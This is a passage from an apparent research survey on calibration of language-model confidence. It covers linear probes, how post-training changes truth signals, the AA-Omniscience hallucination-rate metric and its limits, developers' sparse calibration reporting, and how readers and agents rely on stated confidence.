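The labeled answers needed to train a probe can also improve the calibration of other confidence measures. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe had an ECE of 0.141, while three of the four measures based on the model's output had ECEs between 0.221 and 0.629. After Platt scaling, the probe still had the best Brier score, but only slightly, at 0.184 compared with 0.187 to 0.198 for the others.

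Recalibration helps less when a model's stated confidence has little relation to correctness. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, describes models whose activations clearly showed when a calculation was using corrupted input, but whose stated confidence worked more like a yes-or-no check of whether the output looked plausible.

Probes often fail on new kinds of question, perhaps partly because most are linear. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), small nonlinear probes trained only on TriviaQA did better than conventional ones in five of six tests on other data. But a probe can lose its calibration even when it still ranks answers well, as Xi and colleagues' factual probe did on mathematics problems.

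A probe can also get a high AUROC just by recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for this by including a measure of difficulty in the baseline. Activations from early in a solution added little to that baseline when comparing different questions, but they still helped to separate two attempts at the same question.

### Measurements before and after post-training

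To tell whether post-training preserved, improved or weakened the internal signal, researchers have to probe the base model as well as the finished assistant. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, using simple true and false statements. They calculated a truth direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and used it to classify statements in the instruct version. Across six sets of statements, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of a direction calculated in the instruct model itself. Results were similar for a version with only supervised fine-tuning.

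Du and colleagues also examined entropy neurons as a possible cause of the difference in confidence between the base and instruct models. These neurons make a model's token probabilities sharper or flatter without changing their order, much as temperature does. The base and instruct models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain the difference.

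The direction for stated confidence also partly survives post-training. Miao and Ungar added confidence vectors from base models to the instruct versions. In Llama-3.1-8B's instruct model, this raised average stated confidence from 11.4% at the lowest strength to 95.8% at the highest. They suggest that instruct models may still have an accurate internal signal but fail to express it. The transfer shows that the vector still controls the stated number, but it doesn't establish that the accuracy signal is intact.

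Post-training changes some representations of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred between ordinary factual statements and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) much better in base models than in chat models. A probe trained on ordinary factual statements may therefore miss a chat model's sycophantic errors.

None of these before-and-after comparisons measures calibration on the model's own answers. Classifying "The city of Paris is in France" is also much easier than estimating the chance that an answer about an obscure person is right. In the closest test, by Huang's group, probes detected errors about equally well with and without extra DPO training, but the test started from an instruct model and reported only AUROC. Most of the other evidence comes from models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. To test a truthfulness intervention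 more fully, researchers would need to train one probe on the model before the intervention and another after it, then compare the probes' calibration as well as their AUROC.

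## Observations of deployed models and their users

The leading commercial models are closed, so outside researchers can't probe their activations or compare them with their base models. Researchers can still record which questions a model gets right, gets wrong or declines. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes such figures for the models of late 2026.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

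The company's test, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers every question once, without tools. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three figures:

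accuracy = right ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + declined)

The hallucination rate excludes right answers. A rate of 59% means that, of the questions a model failed to get right, it answered 59% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the rest. The share of its answers that are false can be much lower.

The net score rises by one point for a right answer, falls by one for a wrong answer and doesn't change when the model declines to answer. This is threshold scoring with a 50% threshold. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

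### The figures for late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates on the results page. The effort setting in the table controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and a tilde marks a figure calculated from the published ones.

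| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | ~68% or more | 59% | ~19% or less |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Max | 68% | ~69% | ~22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | ~65% | 50% | ~17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | ~59% | 11% | ~5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | ~48% or less | 4% | ~2–4% |

The calculation uses the net score. With accuracy a and hallucination rate h, both as fractions, the net score divided by 100 is a − h(1 − a), so

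a = (net score ÷ 100 + h) ÷ (1 + h)

Carbon's net score of 54 implies an accuracy of (0.54 + 0.11) ÷ 1.11, or about 59%, and Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies about 65%. The third-highest net score is 46 and Argon isn't in the top three, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy is at least 68% if the ranking still included the older Fable 5.1.

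Astra has a hallucination rate about 15 times Argon's, but the share of questions it answers correctly is also at least 20 percentage points higher. The Gemini models decline to answer far more often. Carbon gives about 13 right answers for every wrong one, and Opus 5.5 gives about four.

That is a large improvement over the models of November 2025. Easier questions don't explain it, because the current version of the test dropped questions that most models had learned to answer. There is also little sign that models had memorized the published questions, since net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

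### Why the rate isn't a calibration measure

The hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, can rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, guesses on 40 with even odds, and declines 20. It gets 60 right and 20 wrong, so its rate is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to the 20 it declined, it gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and its rate is 20 ÷ 20, or 100%. It still makes 20 errors, and its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, rises from 40 to 60.

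Its calibration needn't have changed either. In both cases the model could be perfectly calibrated by giving 100% confidence for facts it has learned and 50% for its guesses.

This quirk affects the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Together, these two components would give the model in the example 8.5 points before it learned the 20 facts and 8 points afterwards.

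Models with the same hallucination rate can also differ widely in calibration. If three models each got 60 questions right, got 20 wrong and declined 20, AA-Omniscience would give all three an accuracy of 60%, a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 50%. The table shows how their calibration could differ if they also stated their confidence in their 80 answers.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
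|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% in every answer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 75% in every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| C | 90% in 60 answers (54 right), 30% in 20 answers (6 right) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Model A is overconfident, B is calibrated but uninformative, and C is both calibrated and informative. The test can't distinguish them because it records whether a model answered, and none of its four marks reflects how sure the model was. The test also can't measure internal confidence by agreement among samples, because each model answers each question only once.

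Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, looked for a link between declining to answer and calibration in real models. They wrote 3,000 questions that should be impossible or very hard for a model to answer. The questions are about invented people and things, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. They measured how often 14 models declined or hedged, and separately how well the models' stated confidence matched the accuracy of their unhedged answers.

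The models' combined scores ranged widely, from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all of the models could find a fact that was in the document. Models that declined to answer more often weren't reliably better calibrated when they did answer.

With only 14 models, the study could have missed a moderate link. The questions also make calibration look worse than it would in ordinary use, since any direct answer about an invented person is wrong. Şenol and colleagues excluded responses that used reasoning tokens, so their results don't cover models at maximum effort. Still, the result is a reason not to treat Argon's 4% as evidence that its confidence is accurate.

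### Why the differences can't be traced to training

Google may have trained its models to abstain while OpenAI and Anthropic rewarded guessing, but the same figures could arise in other ways, and the developers mostly don't disclose their training methods.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) came out four weeks before the results for Carbon, which answers at least ten percentage points more questions correctly than Argon but has a higher hallucination rate. Carbon gives roughly four or more additional right answers for each additional wrong one. It may have more facts stored, or it may answer at a lower level of confidence, or both. Only the second would be a change in how it responds to uncertainty, and the counts of right and wrong answers are compatible with either.

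A developer can also decide, for product reasons, how confident a model must be before it answers. Yona and colleagues write that companies are often unwilling to lose correct answers by having models abstain more. Two models with identical internal confidence would have very different hallucination rates if one answered above 20% confidence and the other above 80%.

Effort settings complicate the comparison further. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are for "max" effort and the Google figures for "high", which was the top setting for Argon. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning made models hallucinate more and abstain less. But the length of the reasoning is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. Across the tasks in the Intelligence Index, Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra at max effort. (Those averages also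 cover coding and other kinds of work, so the difference on AA-Omniscience alone could be smaller.)

The test also forbids tools, while many people use these models with web search. A model that guesses freely from memory may do much better with search if it can detect when it needs to look the answer up.

### Stated confidence in frontier models

Researchers can measure a closed model's calibration just by asking it how confident it is in each answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses an official prompt that requires an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Every run therefore produces the data needed to calculate expected calibration error (ECE).

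Artificial Analysis uses that prompt for HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Its method specifies accuracy scores for the whole set and for each half, but no calibration score. ECE, AUROC and the Brier score could be calculated from the same questions.

An overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) falls as it gets more questions right. If a new generation of models halves its ECE on a test as hard as Humanity's Last Exam, the reason may be only that the models solve more of the questions. Average confidence and AUROC would show whether their confidence had also become a better indicator of which answers were wrong.

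The limited evidence from other tests points to overconfidence. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite the original SimpleQA study, in which every model's stated confidence was higher than its accuracy. Those models are now old, and Grok-4 and GPT-5, which Wu's group tested more recently, also have successors. These results do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

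### What developers publish

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration results, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in nine reports on later models. The nine reports came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI, and some covered open models such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. All nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests.

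They describe the review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. It also predates the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models. But it shows that companies didn't normally publish calibration measurements in the first half of 2026, even when they had the expertise to make them. Researchers at Anthropic, for instance, had published one of the most detailed early studies of calibration in 2022.

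Developers publish error rates, but these are hard to interpret without knowing how they were measured. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Early copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the first pair of figures and nearly five times Astra's in the second. OpenAI then changed the metric again. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

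OpenAI's 2% for GPT-6 Astra also cannot be compared with the 59% that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures come from different tests of different models, and "hallucination rate" has no standard denominator. Each of the three imaginary models above gives 20 wrong answers, which is 20% of all questions, 25% of the answers given, or 50% by the definition in AA-Omniscience.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in method, like leaving out basic training settings. This is easy for tests with short answers, which require only a confidence and a mark for each answer. Long answers are harder because a single response may contain many claims, some right and some wrong, and researchers have no agreed way to score confidence in the whole response.

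### How people read confident and hedged answers

A calibrated confidence score helps readers only if it changes what they do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who show that people adjust their trust to how confident a model appears. Other studies they cite suggest that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant.

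Readers respond to wording, so wording that is too confident or too hesitant can harm them. False confidence does the most harm where readers can't easily spot errors themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the examples of invented court decisions and incorrect drug dosages, which models have presented without any warning.

Discrimination also affects whether calibrated wording leads to better decisions. The table shows how a reader would fare with each of the three imaginary models if they relied on any answer given with at least 80% confidence and looked up the rest. It assumes that looking something up always reveals the truth.

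| Model | Answers looked up | Right answers looked up needlessly | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 100%) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B (always 75%) | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| C (90% or 30%) | 20 | 6 | 6 |

With model B, the reader avoids every error, but only by checking every answer, which they could have done without any stated confidence. Model C lets the reader catch 14 of the 20 errors by checking a quarter of the answers. If a developer fixed model A's overconfidence by lowering every stated confidence to 75%, the model would have a perfect ECE, but the reader would have to check every answer to avoid the errors.

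The example also assumes that readers take a number at face value. Most hedges are words, which readers may interpret differently than the model's developers intended. If a model uses "probably" for answers that are right 60% of the time, a reader who takes it to mean 80% will rely on answers that don't meet the standard they set. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a related argument by Ulmer and colleagues (2026) that a model with accurate probabilities can still mislead people if it expresses doubt in an unnatural way. To measure calibration as readers experience it, researchers would need to ask readers how likely they think each answer is to be right, then compare those estimates with how often the answers are right.

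Faithful confidence raises a similar problem. Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Readers are likely to think it means the answer is probably true, and so to believe mistakes a faithful model makes consistently.

Commercial pressure may also discourage useful hedges. Reward models tend to score confident wording higher, and people who pay for an assistant may prefer one that sounds sure. Hu, Zhang and colleagues cite research on refusals of unsafe requests, in which users found blunt refusals frustrating and wanted more nuance. If this holds for factual questions, users might accept a hedged answer more readily than "I don't know".

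### Programs that act on a model's confidence

Other programs increasingly use models' answers. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, must choose at each step whether to act, search for more information or ask a person. Yona and colleagues argue that access to search makes accurate confidence more important, because a model whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy will search too often or too rarely and will have no reliable way to weigh a document that contradicts it.

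Small errors in confidence also compound over many steps. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in each of ten independent steps but is right 85% of the time. A calibration test on single questions would measure an error of only 0.10, but the agent would put its chance of completing all ten steps correctly at about 60%, when the true figure is about 20%.
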